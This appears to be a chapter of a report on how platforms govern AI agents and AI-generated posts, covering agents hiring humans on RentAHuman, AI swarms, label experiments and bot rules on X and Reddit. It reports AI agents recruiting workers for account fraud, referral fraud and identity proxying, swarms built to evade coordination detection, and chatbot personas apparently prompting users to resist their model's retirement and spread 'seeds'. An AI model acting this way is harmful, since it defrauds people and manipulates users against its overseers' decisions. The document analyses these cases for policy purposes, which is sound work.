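In François's scheme of actors, behaviour and content, organising counts as behaviour, so an operator can act against it without judging the opinion being promoted, such as whether rent control is a good idea. The best-known rule on behaviour bans coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

The rule applies only to activity that is both coordinated and deceptive. If 400 real tenants paste the same letter under the mayor's posts, they are coordinating, but the rule doesn't apply because they aren't pretending to be anyone else. It would apply to one person posting as 400 invented tenants, even if every letter were accurate.

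The rule also does not cover an agent that openly identifies itself as an AI and asks 3,000 residents to do tasks, because it is a single account and deceives nobody. An operator that wants to restrict this kind of recruitment needs a separate rule, and should be able to explain what harm the recruitment does without deception. One possible harm is that the agent replaces human organisers, who could have refused.

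### Agents that hire people

The clearest evidence of software recruiting people comes from RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people to do tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software: 52 through a programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects AI models to outside tools.

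People can also use these channels, so 99 is not a count of autonomous agents. Some of the posting looks automated, though. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, and some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's computer. A poster using the name "Clawdia" wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.

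Two coders independently looked for abuse and sorted what they found into six classes.

| Type of abuse | Listings | Example | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phoning a public library and reporting the answers to a program | $10 |
| Account fraud | 8 | Creating Gmail accounts in bulk | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account, with 500 places on offer | $1 |
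| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with cryptocurrency exchanges through referral links | $4 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Standing in for someone else in job interviews | $60 an hour |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes | $60 |

These classes add up to 35 listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 abusive ones when they tested simple screening rules, so between about 12% and 17% of the listings were abusive. The rules caught all 51 with one false alarm. That result probably overstates how well the rules would work on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones.

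The study also measured offers much better than it measured completed work. The listings advertised 12,049 places for workers, and by the paper's figures workers had filled fewer than 3% of them. Plenty of people were willing to do the work, and the median listing received 29 applications. Applicants had little way of knowing who wanted to hire them, because 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including all 99 posted through the software channels.

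YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a later set of 779 tasks, nearly all from RentAHuman, at the end of May. Almost half required the worker to do something in the physical world. About 31% asked for proof of identity, 24% involved the worker's own account on another service, and 16% required a public post. Among 72 listings whose labels linked the requester to an agent or bot, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label. But those 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody had verified the labels, so YeckehZaare treats the differences as a question for further research.

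A rule against AI-run accounts would not apply if an agent paid a hundred people to post its message publicly from their own accounts, because each account would belong to a real person with an ordinary history. The platform operator would have to detect the payment or the coordination. Neither study found agents building a political following this way, and most of the abuse in the February sample was ordinary fraud.

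### Swarms

Schroeder and colleagues worry about a larger kind of coordination, the malicious AI swarm, which they define as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses as they arrive, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to catch because they repeated themselves on a schedule. Each agent in a swarm could have its own slang, posting hours and opinions on topics such as football.

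Some of the dangers that Schroeder and colleagues describe concern what people believe, such as a false impression that most people agree, and others concern what people do. They suggest that swarms could work at the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins, and tip people into joining in. Their paper draws on earlier research to argue that these harms could happen, but it doesn't measure a swarm that has mobilised anyone. In tests, however, AI agents have pressed real people to act.

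Schroeder and colleagues recommend detecting AI swarms by looking for statistically unusual coordination instead of judging what messages say. They acknowledge that genuine grassroots movements also appear in bursts and that attackers could train swarms to imitate them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as cases, argues that conflict makes it even harder to separate civic expression, political mobilisation and coordinated manipulation. An operator that suspends accounts on statistical evidence alone will probably suspend a real movement's accounts eventually, possibly on the day of its march. Schroeder and colleagues propose that companies promptly disclose when they have flagged an account for coordination and give people a way to contest mistakes.

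### Users who campaign for a chatbot

People can also campaign for a chatbot without being hired to. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 11% of the posts that were clear enough to classify concerned collective action, such as circulating petitions. Fortune (2026) reported that a podcast host interviewing OpenAI's chief executive in February said his show was receiving thousands of chat messages about the model.

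Some of the campaigners apparently used GPT-4o to write their appeals. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were "clearly written by 4o" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). This was one recipient's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how many were. Even if it was right, a customer who asks a chatbot to write a complaint is using a tool, because the customer has decided to complain and puts their own name to the message.

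A more worrying possibility is that the model itself made users want to complain. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Wu's data fit this idea, since trust and the relationship with the model were the most common reasons users gave for keeping it, appearing in 37% of the posts that gave a reason. But the data fit other explanations equally well, and people have also campaigned for discontinued products that never spoke to them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that some users depended on the model for work while others felt attached to it as a companion, and that losing the choice of model turned their separate complaints into a collective protest.

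*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes cases in which the chatbot appears to have taken more of the initiative. Based on a reading of at least hundreds of Reddit accounts, it reports that some users believed they had "awakened" a persona, most often in GPT-4o. They posted the persona's long manifestos, founded forums for it and campaigned for AI rights. Many also spread "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in another person's chatbot. According to the essay, many of these users did not seem the type to start such a project on their own.

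In the discussion under the essay, the author reported recording 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that around 30% of cases led to a project. These figures come from informal searching, and people who post constantly about their chatbot are the easiest to find. Commenters on the essay disputed the word "parasitic". One argued that users may be acting out of misguided altruism, thinking they are helping a fellow being in trouble. The author answered that good motives don't settle whether the persona harms its user. The disagreement matters less to an operator than it might seem, because a user who volunteers happily may still be carrying out a plan that no human made.

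One of these efforts became an organisation, the United Foundation of AI Rights, which Michael Samadi founded after conversations with a GPT-4o chatbot he called Maya, according to Crouse (2025), in *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks*. Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports that the group claims three human and seven AI members and says it formed at the AIs' request. A Change.org petition, *Stop the Silent Erasure of Digital Beings*, is written in Maya's voice and had 183 signatures. Readers can't tell from the petition whether a chatbot wrote it, whether a person edited it, or whose idea it was.

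### Five questions

An operator can't observe whose idea a campaign was, but it can ask about things that leave some trace:

- Is there a named target? A message to Rosa has one, and a post to the whole city does not.
- Does the message request a commitment, such as joining, signing, paying, turning up or doing a task?
- Does the contact continue, so that the agent keeps track of people and returns to them?
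- Is there hidden coordination, meaning that accounts conceal who they are or that they work together?
- Does a human answer for it? This person must have approved the request, and must be able to explain it and stop the agent.

The answers serve different purposes, so they should not be added up. Hidden coordination alone justifies action under the existing rules on inauthentic behaviour. Without it, an agent is recruiting or organising if its message asks for a commitment and also has a named target or is part of continued contact. The operator should allow this only if a human takes responsibility for it, and can treat other messages as speech.

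| Case | Named target | Commitment | Continued contact | Hidden coordination | Human who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI essay for rent control | No | No | No | No | Not needed | Speech |
| The same essay, ending in a petition link | No | A signature | No, unless the agent writes to signers | No | Not needed for the essay | Speech |
| Agent running a group chat | The members | Yes, if it assigns tasks | Yes | No, if it declares itself | Depends on the group | Organising, if it assigns tasks |
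| Agent paying people to deliver leaflets | Each worker | A paid task | Until the worker proves delivery | Possibly | Often unclear | Recruitment |
| Human union using AI to draft messages | Its members | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Organising by humans |
| AI-run fundraising appeal | Only if it writes to individuals | Money | Only if it follows up | No | The charity, if its staff approve the appeal | Speech if public, recruitment if it pursues donors |

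The essay is easy to classify as speech. The petition link adds a request, but a reader who ignores it hears nothing more, so it remains close to ordinary advocacy. This changes if the agent receives signers' email addresses from the petition and starts using them to ask for money. The operator of a petition site should therefore focus more on what happens to the addresses than on who wrote the text.

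An agent that translates messages in the group chat and reminds people of a meeting the members have arranged is doing clerical work. If it also decides who should visit which building and chases those who haven't gone, it is organising the members. They could name one person to approve the agent's tasks and switch it off if necessary.

The leaflet case resembles the Barcelona delivery. The worker has agreed to do a physical task for an employer who may be a program, and the worker may not know which campaign is paying. The social network where the agent posts its essays can do little about this, because the offer appears on a marketplace and the leaflets go through letterboxes. The marketplace would have to ask who is responsible for the task before listing it.

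The answers to the first three questions are the same for the union as for a dangerous agent. The union contacts particular people, asks them to strike or pay dues, and keeps in touch for years. It passes because its officials decide what to ask for and its members can vote them out. An operator that banned AI-generated text from all organising would stop the union's secretary from using a model to shorten a letter, without protecting anyone.

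The same fundraising appeal can be speech or recruitment, depending on how a charity uses it. A charity that posts an AI-written appeal on its own page is speaking to anyone who visits. If its AI agent sends the appeal to a widow, notes that she gave £20 last year and writes again on Thursday, the agent is recruiting a donor. The charity can still answer for this, provided a member of staff approved the follow-ups as well as the first message.

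### Where the line gives way

Speech can recruit people without including a request. An agent that is forbidden to ask for help could write, "Forty neighbours are meeting at the fountain at ten", and get the same result as an invitation. The manifestos and seeds that chatbot users spread on Reddit often had no named target. The test would class many of them as speech, although some readers went on to found forums.

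The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945). Texas required paid union organisers to get a card from the state before soliciting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Automobile Workers, gave a speech there without a card, inviting the audience to join a union and asking one man, Pat O'Sullivan, by name. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt, reasoning that a speaker could not safely praise unions if some listeners might take the praise as an invitation. An operator has more freedom than Texas had, but its moderators would have the same trouble interpreting messages. They will usually find it easier to show that an agent contacted the same 3,000 people every week than to decide whether a sentence was a request.

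A strict rule could also burden human organisers who lack staff. Suppose the tenants' group has two volunteers and 300 members who speak three languages. If a volunteer must read every message before the agent sends it, at two minutes each, one mailing takes ten hours:

300 messages × 2 minutes = 600 minutes

A large union can assign an employee to this, and a property company can assign several. The tenants would probably give up the agent. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that personal AI tools could help more people who lack time or fluency take part in civic life, if users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone. A fairer rule would let a volunteer approve the request, the recipients and the limits on follow-up once, then let the agent handle the individual messages. This rule would be less safe, since the agent might say something in the 214th conversation that the volunteer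 would never have approved, but the volunteer could correct it and would have to answer for it.

The person who answers for an agent also needs some protection. A public register of everyone who organises with AI would expose people to the same reprisals that NAACP members risked when Alabama demanded their names. The operator could keep the name private and show other users only that someone is responsible. A government might still demand the record, so a group that organises against its own government may reasonably prefer to do without an agent.

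Dishonest operations can supply a name cheaply. Some listings on RentAHuman offered $60 an hour to people willing to represent someone else in interviews and daily meetings, and an agent that needs a human to answer for it could advertise for one. A name on a form will therefore prove little. The operator can learn more by asking the person named why the agent wrote to Rosa and telling them to make it stop.

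## Rules for AI-generated posts: label, demote, stop paying or remove

Most AI-generated posts don't ask anyone to join, pay or turn up. An operator that treats them as speech still has to decide whether to label them, show them to fewer people, stop paying for them or take them down. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content, and the other 13 relied on their general rules. Those 27 took six kinds of action between them, and most took several.

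| Action | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing rules, such as those on scams and impersonation, to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Label AI-generated content or ask users to disclose it | 18 |
| Teach users about AI-generated content or help them filter it | 17 |
| Control what the platform's own AI tools produce and how users share it | 14 |
| Limit what AI-generated content can earn | 6 |
| Restrict AI-generated posts that break no other rule | 5 |

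In spring 2025, a typical platform treated AI-generated scams like any other scam and asked users to label other AI-generated posts. Users risked little by leaving the label off. Thirteen platforms said they would add a missing label themselves, and only five threatened repeat offenders with a further penalty. Only Pinterest and Vimeo let people challenge an incorrect label. The survey covers the policies platforms published, which may differ from what their moderators did.

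### From labels to reach and pay

In 2026 several large platforms went further and began to limit how far AI-generated posts spread and how much they earn.

YouTube mainly withholds money, and its policy bars three kinds of channel from sharing in its revenue: those with generic or repetitive videos, those that rely on shock or emotional manipulation, and those that use AI-generated "experts" to give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics. A channel can lose its income from all its videos, not just the offending ones. Creators can still earn money from invented characters they make with AI.

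A spokesperson said in July 2026 that this was not a new policy, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). But YouTube did change the wording. In June, YouTube told creators they were fine if the average viewer could clearly tell their videos apart, and mentioned educational value only among its examples. By August, the main test also required each video to "deliver creative, educational, or other value". It is much easier for a reviewer to check whether two videos differ than whether either is valuable.

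In December 2026 YouTube announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer earn a share of subscription revenue. They may still earn advertising money if they meet YouTube's other rules, according to Hindustan Times' *YouTube changes AI Music monetisation rules*. Suppose a $1 million subscription pool is divided according to plays, and AI-generated songs get 8% of them. Excluding those songs from the pool would move $80,000 to other musicians while keeping the songs available to listeners. The music service Tidal also first refused to pay for AI-generated music but later decided to remove it, according to Engadget's *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue*.

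LinkedIn and Snapchat limit the reach of some AI-generated posts instead. According to The Decoder, LinkedIn keeps generic AI-generated posts mostly within the author's network, and also targets mass-produced comments and replies that merely repeat the original post. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) announced that Snapchat would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its public video feed. The creator's followers can still see them.

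In December 2026 Instagram extended its labelling rule from realistic video and audio to photorealistic images. It enforces the rule by limiting reach. It now warns creators before they publish a file that carries signs of AI, and it can stop recommending the entire profile of a creator who repeatedly ignores the rule, according to Business Today's *Instagram may limit reach of AI content without labels*. Business Standard's *Instagram tightens AI profile rules, targets undisclosed virtual personas* explains that the rule on AI-generated influencers depends on who appears to be behind the profile, so a real person who retouches photographs with AI doesn't need the profile label.

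Chinese platforms also punish accounts. The social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) bans accounts if an AI tool runs them or generates and publishes all their posts, according to *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li, 2026). Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, said in March 2026 that it had acted on 42,000 vulgar or rule-breaking AI-generated items since the start of the year and penalised about 14,000 accounts.

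The table compares these rules with Stack Overflow's ban, which covers AI-assisted text as well as text written entirely by a model.

| Platform | What triggers the rule | Penalty | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, videos | Repetitive or manipulative channels, and AI "experts" on sensitive topics | No share of revenue for the channel | Original stories or commentary, even if made with AI |
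| YouTube, music | Fully AI-generated songs | No share of subscription revenue | Advertising revenue, if the songs meet other rules |
| LinkedIn | Generic AI-generated posts and automated comments | Little reach beyond the author's network | AI help with writing |
| Snapchat | Wholly AI-generated videos | No recommendations on Spotlight | Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, video or audio | A label that the creator cannot remove | Unrealistic content and minor edits |
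| Instagram, posts | Realistic AI-generated content without a label | Less reach, and eventually none in recommendations for the whole profile | Minor edits and clearly stylised work |
| Instagram, profiles | An undisclosed AI-generated person | Less reach | Labelled profiles, and real people who use AI tools |
| Xiaohongshu | An AI tool that runs the account or publishes all its posts | Account ban | People who use AI responsibly in their own creative work |
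| Douyin | AI-generated content that is vulgar or breaks other rules | Less reach, or a temporary or permanent ban | AI-generated content that follows the rules |
| Stack Overflow | Any AI-generated or AI-assisted content | Removal, less prominence or account suspension | The text on a user's own profile |

### Choosing a trigger

Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, makes cartoons about a kitten and its muscular father. He thinks up each story, uses ChatGPT to draw the characters and another model to animate them, and edits the result. Each clip takes him one or two hours. By August 2025 his YouTube channel had nearly 600,000 subscribers and had earned him as much as $9,000 in a month, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. Whether a platform should restrict his clips depends on what it objects to.

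If a platform objects to **any use of AI**, it has to remove the kitten post. Such a rule is easy to state, and it suits a site whose members come for first-hand experience or answers from people. It also restricts people who have little to do with the problem. Yelp forbids reviewers to draft or revise their reviews with a chatbot, so a diner with dyslexia who asks one to correct her spelling breaks the rule. A Vietnamese programmer who writes his own answer and has a model translate it would probably break Stack Overflow's rule. Medium avoids some of this harm by exempting grammar and spelling checkers from its disclosure rule. A ban on AI also doesn't stop people from writing fake restaurant reviews by hand.

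A rule about **realistic depictions** does not cover the kitten, because nobody will mistake it for a real cat. It does cover the fake clips of celebrities rescuing people from floods in Texas that circulated in July 2025. But Gao and colleagues found that platforms usually apply such rules to images, audio and video, so an invented eyewitness account in text needs no label. The rule can also affect honest speakers. If a man who has lost his voice to illness posts a video in which a clone of his voice reads his words, the audio is synthetic even though the message is his own. A translated video that copies the speaker's voice raises the same problem.

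This trigger is awkward for satire. A realistic fake of the mayor may be funny because it looks real for a second, and a label could spoil the joke, though the same joke as a cartoon would be exempt. Less prominent labels can help. YouTube puts most of its labels in the expanded description, but it puts more prominent ones on the video itself for subjects such as health, news, elections and finance, so a joke about an election would still get the prominent label.

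Snapchat's rule concerns a **lack of human contribution**, which is useful against people who generate hundreds of videos without looking at them. It is unclear whether Garilao would pass, because he invented the stories and assembled the clips, but AI generated every frame and every spoken line. The answer depends on whether contribution means ideas or footage.

The same choice matters to a disabled user who can type only a few words a minute and asks a model to turn her notes into a post. All the thought is hers, though few of the words are. A fair rule would count her thinking, but the finished post shows little evidence of it. Translation and satire pass easily as long as a person wrote the original text or the joke. A propagandist who spends all day perfecting one fake also passes easily, because this trigger is better at catching careless posts than malicious ones.

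**Low quality** is closer to what users mean when they complain about "slop". YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, has said that the company is "agnostic" about creators' tools, according to Engadget's *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*. Channels with too much off-putting content can lose their pay whether or not they use AI, according to Search Engine Journal. This is fair to translators and disabled users, whose tools don't count against them. But someone has to judge quality, and people disagree about it. A critic told NPR that one of the kitten clips existed purely to get engagement, while viewers had watched it more than two million times. A classifier may treat a satirist who uses the same format every day as a source of templated content. A well-made fake of a candidate taking a bribe would pass a quality test.

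**Deception** is the easiest trigger to justify, because it identifies a harm. It covers an account that hides the fact that its influencer is AI-generated, and it doesn't affect Garilao, the translator, the disabled user or any satirist whose audience gets the joke. But a feed can still fill up with tedious posts that are honestly labelled, and Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, points out that Instagram's profile rule didn't cover other kinds of AI slop. Moderators may also need facts from outside the post, such as whether a staircase really collapsed.

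YouTube's rule on AI "experts" shows that these triggers can overlap. It targets content that presents itself as a human expert, which sounds like a rule against deception, but its examples include an AI "doctor" who gives health advice, with no exception for one that is clearly labelled. The penalty also has little effect in some of the worst cases. A fake doctor who makes his money selling supplements can do without YouTube's advertising revenue, and so can anyone who posts for political reasons.

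An operator can respond differently to different kinds of AI-generated posts. Labeling makes sense for realistic pictures, because the person who posted one may have done nothing wrong and viewers may still want to know how it was made. Repetitive posts mainly waste people's attention, so an operator can reduce their reach or pay. Removal is easier to defend for posts that seriously deceive people than for posts that are merely dull.

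### What labels change

Gao and colleagues note that AI labels have sometimes improved and sometimes reduced trust and people's recognition of misleading content. The effect seems to depend on what people are reading and what the researchers measured.

In the experiment on labels and persuasion mentioned earlier, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not reduce this shift. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

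Labels on news headlines had more effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested them on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and found that calling a headline AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of calling it false. It appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a model had written it. Participants tended to assume that AI had written a labelled headline with no human supervision. A newspaper that used a model to shorten a true headline and labelled it AI-generated would therefore lose some readers' trust for no good reason.

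The two results may differ because readers can judge an argument about college sport for themselves but have to trust the source of a headline. This matters for laws that require labels, because a label that reduces belief in true and false reports alike discourages honest uses of AI as well as deceptive ones.

Labelling some posts might also make unlabelled ones look more trustworthy. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" when they put warnings on false news headlines. Without warnings, participants considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, participants considered sharing 16% of those and 36% of the rest.

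Suppose those rates stay the same however many headlines carry warnings. If a platform marks 30% of its false headlines, the gain and the loss cancel out:

0.3 × 16% + 0.7 × 36% = 30%

A platform that marked fewer would cause more false headlines to spread than one that marked none. An AI label is a milder signal than a fact-checker's warning, so it probably affects unlabelled posts less. The risk still matters because people who intend to deceive have the most reason to remove the data that would lead to a label. When the researchers also marked true headlines as verified, the implied truth effect disappeared. A platform could similarly try marking photographs that carry provenance data from the camera.

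Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos. By the reasoning above, the number of AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label matters just as much, and readers can't work that out from the total.

Notices can also influence the people who post. Stack Overflow tested a banner that reminded users of its ban on AI-generated content. The banner had no significant effect on answer rates, and users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated. This is encouraging, although some people may have hidden their use of AI more carefully. Instagram's warning before publication gives creators a similar chance to comply, and it takes an honest creator a few seconds.

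### Platforms that promote the tools they restrict

LinkedIn used to offer members an AI tool called "enhance your post", but later began demoting posts that sounded AI-enhanced. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting 'AI slop' after previously encouraging it* (2026) accuses the company of this reversal in its title. YouTube similarly gives creators access to Google's Veo video models while it stops paying for some of what people make with AI. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, told NPR in 2025 that platforms weren't taking a firm position against AI content partly because they had all invested in it.

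The companies answer that they object to certain uses of AI, not to the technology itself. In a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*, LinkedIn wrote, "It's OK to use AI to help you write," but objected to overuse "at scale and in an automated way". LinkedIn also withdrew its own "enhance your post" tool and introduced one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

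This answer is partly reasonable, since a company can sell word processors and still filter spam. But a platform that encourages people to use a tool and then penalises the typical result should at least warn them when they use it. LinkedIn's decision to withdraw its tool suggests that the critics were at least partly right.

Snapchat's exemption is harder to defend. In its announcement, Snap promises that videos enhanced or edited with Snapchat's AI tools will remain eligible for recommendation, but it doesn't promise the same for edits made with other companies' tools. Snap has a practical reason to treat its own tools differently, since it knows when someone has used them and can attach a notice. But other companies can attach provenance data, and exempting any edit that carries such data would give viewers the same information without favouring Snap's products.

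Snapchat has also sent creators mixed signals about quality. Duong (2026) reports in *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content* that Snapchat loosened its written conditions for paying creators in April 2026, for instance by deleting a reference to "generic or static reactions". Three months later, Snapchat announced that it would do more to reward originality.

### Demotion or removal

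Demotion suits a platform that can't be sure which posts are AI-generated. Medium and Yelp rely more on limiting the reach of AI-generated text than on finding and removing all of it, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a practical response to unreliable detection. LinkedIn claims that its early tests correctly identified generic content 94% of the time, but The Next Web points out that it has published no data on false positives. If LinkedIn removed posts on this evidence, some people would lose sincere posts about being promoted at work because their writing resembled a chatbot's, whereas demotion would still let their colleagues read them.

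An operator can reverse a mistaken demotion, but the reversal may come too late for a time-sensitive post. If a network demotes a post by a tenants' group about a Thursday council hearing and restores its reach on Friday, the post can no longer help people who missed the hearing. A video that stays interesting for years can recover from the same mistake because people can still watch it later.

Demotion also hurts newcomers most. If Garilao took his 600,000 subscribers to Snapchat, he would still have a large audience without recommendations, but a student who posted her first AI-generated cartoon to 12 followers would reach only those 12. A rule meant to protect new human creators from a flood of AI-generated videos therefore also protects established AI creators from new AI competitors.

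The main objection to demotion is that it is hard to detect. An author sees only that fewer people are viewing the post, which also happens when a post doesn't interest people. Readers notice nothing, and outsiders cannot easily check whether an operator demotes one party's supporters more often than another's. Instagram reduces this problem by notifying creators and offering them a review. Without a notice, demotion can be worse for an author than removal, because an author whose post is removed at least knows there is a decision to challenge.

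Removal makes more sense when a post is harmful even with a small audience. A fake nude image of a classmate does harm if ten people see it, and most platforms already prohibit such images. Removal can also make sense when people must read a post to judge it. If Stack Overflow moved a plausible but wrong answer down the page, a volunteer would still have to check it, and a programmer with the same problem could still find and use it.

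But removal is a blunt penalty, especially when it extends from posts to accounts. YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026 under its policy on inauthentic content, according to Compare the Cloud. The main penalty in YouTube's current policy is loss of pay, with termination reserved for exceptional circumstances. Engadget wrote in December that YouTube had not gone as far as removing videos or songs for being AI-generated, so the channels may have broken other rules as well. A creator who reads only the policy would have trouble predicting the penalty.

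Spotify removes some tracks and demotes others. It said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in a year, according to Fortune (2026). In October it said it had taken 50 million AI-generated tracks that it considered "slop and spam" out of recommendations, Hindustan Times reports. This division is sensible, provided Spotify applies it accurately, because a company can confirm a duplicate by comparing two files, while whether a song is slop is partly a matter of taste.

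An operator can also let users decide whether to demote AI-generated posts. Pixiv's users can hide AI-generated work from their search results, and Pinterest planned a "see fewer" option for some categories. These settings depend on accurate labels, but an artist whose work is mislabeled loses only the users who chose to filter. Users can also see that a filter is on and switch it off.

LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button goes further. It removes the post from the user's own feed (TechCentral.ie, 2026), and LinkedIn also uses the reports to train its detection models. One reader's dislike can therefore affect what other people see. If a few hundred people press the button on every post by a rival or a political opponent, LinkedIn will have to work out whether the posts are AI-generated or the users just want fewer people to see them.

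## Rules for accounts run by AI

Suppose the tenants' agent sends a short, polite and accurate reply to every post on a social network that mentions rent. No single reply would break a rule about AI-generated posts, but few recipients would want the reply. To prevent this, the network's operator needs rules about accounts, which determine whether a program may take part at all and on what terms.

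Operators can choose from four main designs. One relies on an application programming interface (API), which lets programs read and post without going through the website or app that people use.

| Design | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit AI-run accounts | It is simple, and it suits a site whose members come to talk to people | It removes useful bots as well as spam |
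| Require registration and a visible label | Readers know what they are dealing with and can decide whether to reply | A label doesn't limit how much an account posts |
| Admit programs only through the official API | The operator can count, slow down or cut off each program | An agent can control an ordinary web browser instead |
| Give agents a separate venue | People can experiment with agents without filling a human forum | Agents can still post elsewhere, and people can pose as agents |

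Xiaohongshu bans accounts run by AI tools. The drawback is that people who run honest bots are the most likely to obey the ban. X and Reddit instead combine labels with control of the API, and both tightened their rules several times in 2026.

### X's campaign against reply bots

Twitter, now X, began requiring developers to label their bots in March 2020, including bots that people liked, according to The Star's *Not all Twitter bots are bad* (2020). In 2023 it started charging for its API, in some cases tens of thousands of dollars a month or more. Elon Musk, its owner, said this was necessary to end automated spam, but Fortune (2023) reported that the charges also hindered accounts that posted automatic updates on natural disasters and extreme weather.

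OpenClaw agents can use X without its API by controlling the browser on their user's computer, so their traffic looks to X like an ordinary person's. In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and every account associated with it, even if the user was only experimenting. He made an exception for the official API. Mint reports that he also promised to support legitimate uses of agents eventually, but advised people not to connect their bots yet.

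Taken literally, this test would cover a woman who cannot use her hands and dictates posts to software that presses the buttons. The threat to associated accounts is also severe. A newspaper could lose all its accounts because one employee tried out an agent.

By 24 February, X had narrowed the exception so that a program using the API could reply to a post only if the post's author had mentioned or quoted the program's account (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

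X's fuller *Automation rules*, which came in April, allow programs to post news, weather and entertainment but forbid automated likes and unsolicited replies. A bot may send one reply per interaction, and only to someone who has asked for it or clearly shown that they want it. Anyone who wants AI to write the replies needs X's written approval first. X's developer guidance also requires each bot to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a human manages.

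In July, X removed a reported 42,000 chatbot accounts. Bier objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). Bier said most of the accounts posted "thought leadership" about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotions from AI companies (Fernandez, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*, 2026).

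Bier's team posted updates for 24 hours as the spam evolved and X responded, according to Montti. Spammers were still automating replies five months after X had closed the API to uninvited replies, so many had presumably switched to controlling browsers or phones. One user who welcomed the removals also complained about accounts that automated their replies only occasionally. If such accounts are common, Bier's test will miss a lot of spam, because a human taps the screen most of the time.

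The 42,000 figure comes from X. It doesn't show how many such accounts remained, or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people who had only used a scheduling tool.

### Reddit's name tags

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its rules on 25 March 2026 under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land (2026). PoweredbyAI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026) notes that Digg, a would-be competitor to Reddit, had just shut down because it could not control its bots. MediaPost reported that Reddit was removing about 100,000 bot accounts a day, more than twice the number that X announced in July.

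Under Reddit's new rules, accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an "App" label. Huffman told users that anyone who sees the label will know they are dealing with software, according to Social Media Today. Reddit already labelled what these apps posted, and on 31 March it began labelling their profiles too, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

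Reddit may ask an unlabelled account to confirm that a person is behind it if something suggests the account is automated. Only some users will face this check, and Reddit says it does not want their real-world identities, according to *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human* (Shrivastava, 2026). Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, had proposed human checks in 2025, after the Zurich experiment with bots on r/changemyview. Under these rules, the Zurich bots would have had to carry a label marking them as automated, which would have ruined the experiment, or pass the human check.

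Reddit later clarified that "app" includes AI agents and any other account that a human doesn't operate. The label therefore covers both a program that posts football scores and an agent that can argue about immigration. Readers might reasonably want to know which kind has replied to them, a distinction the EU's disclosure duty already makes.

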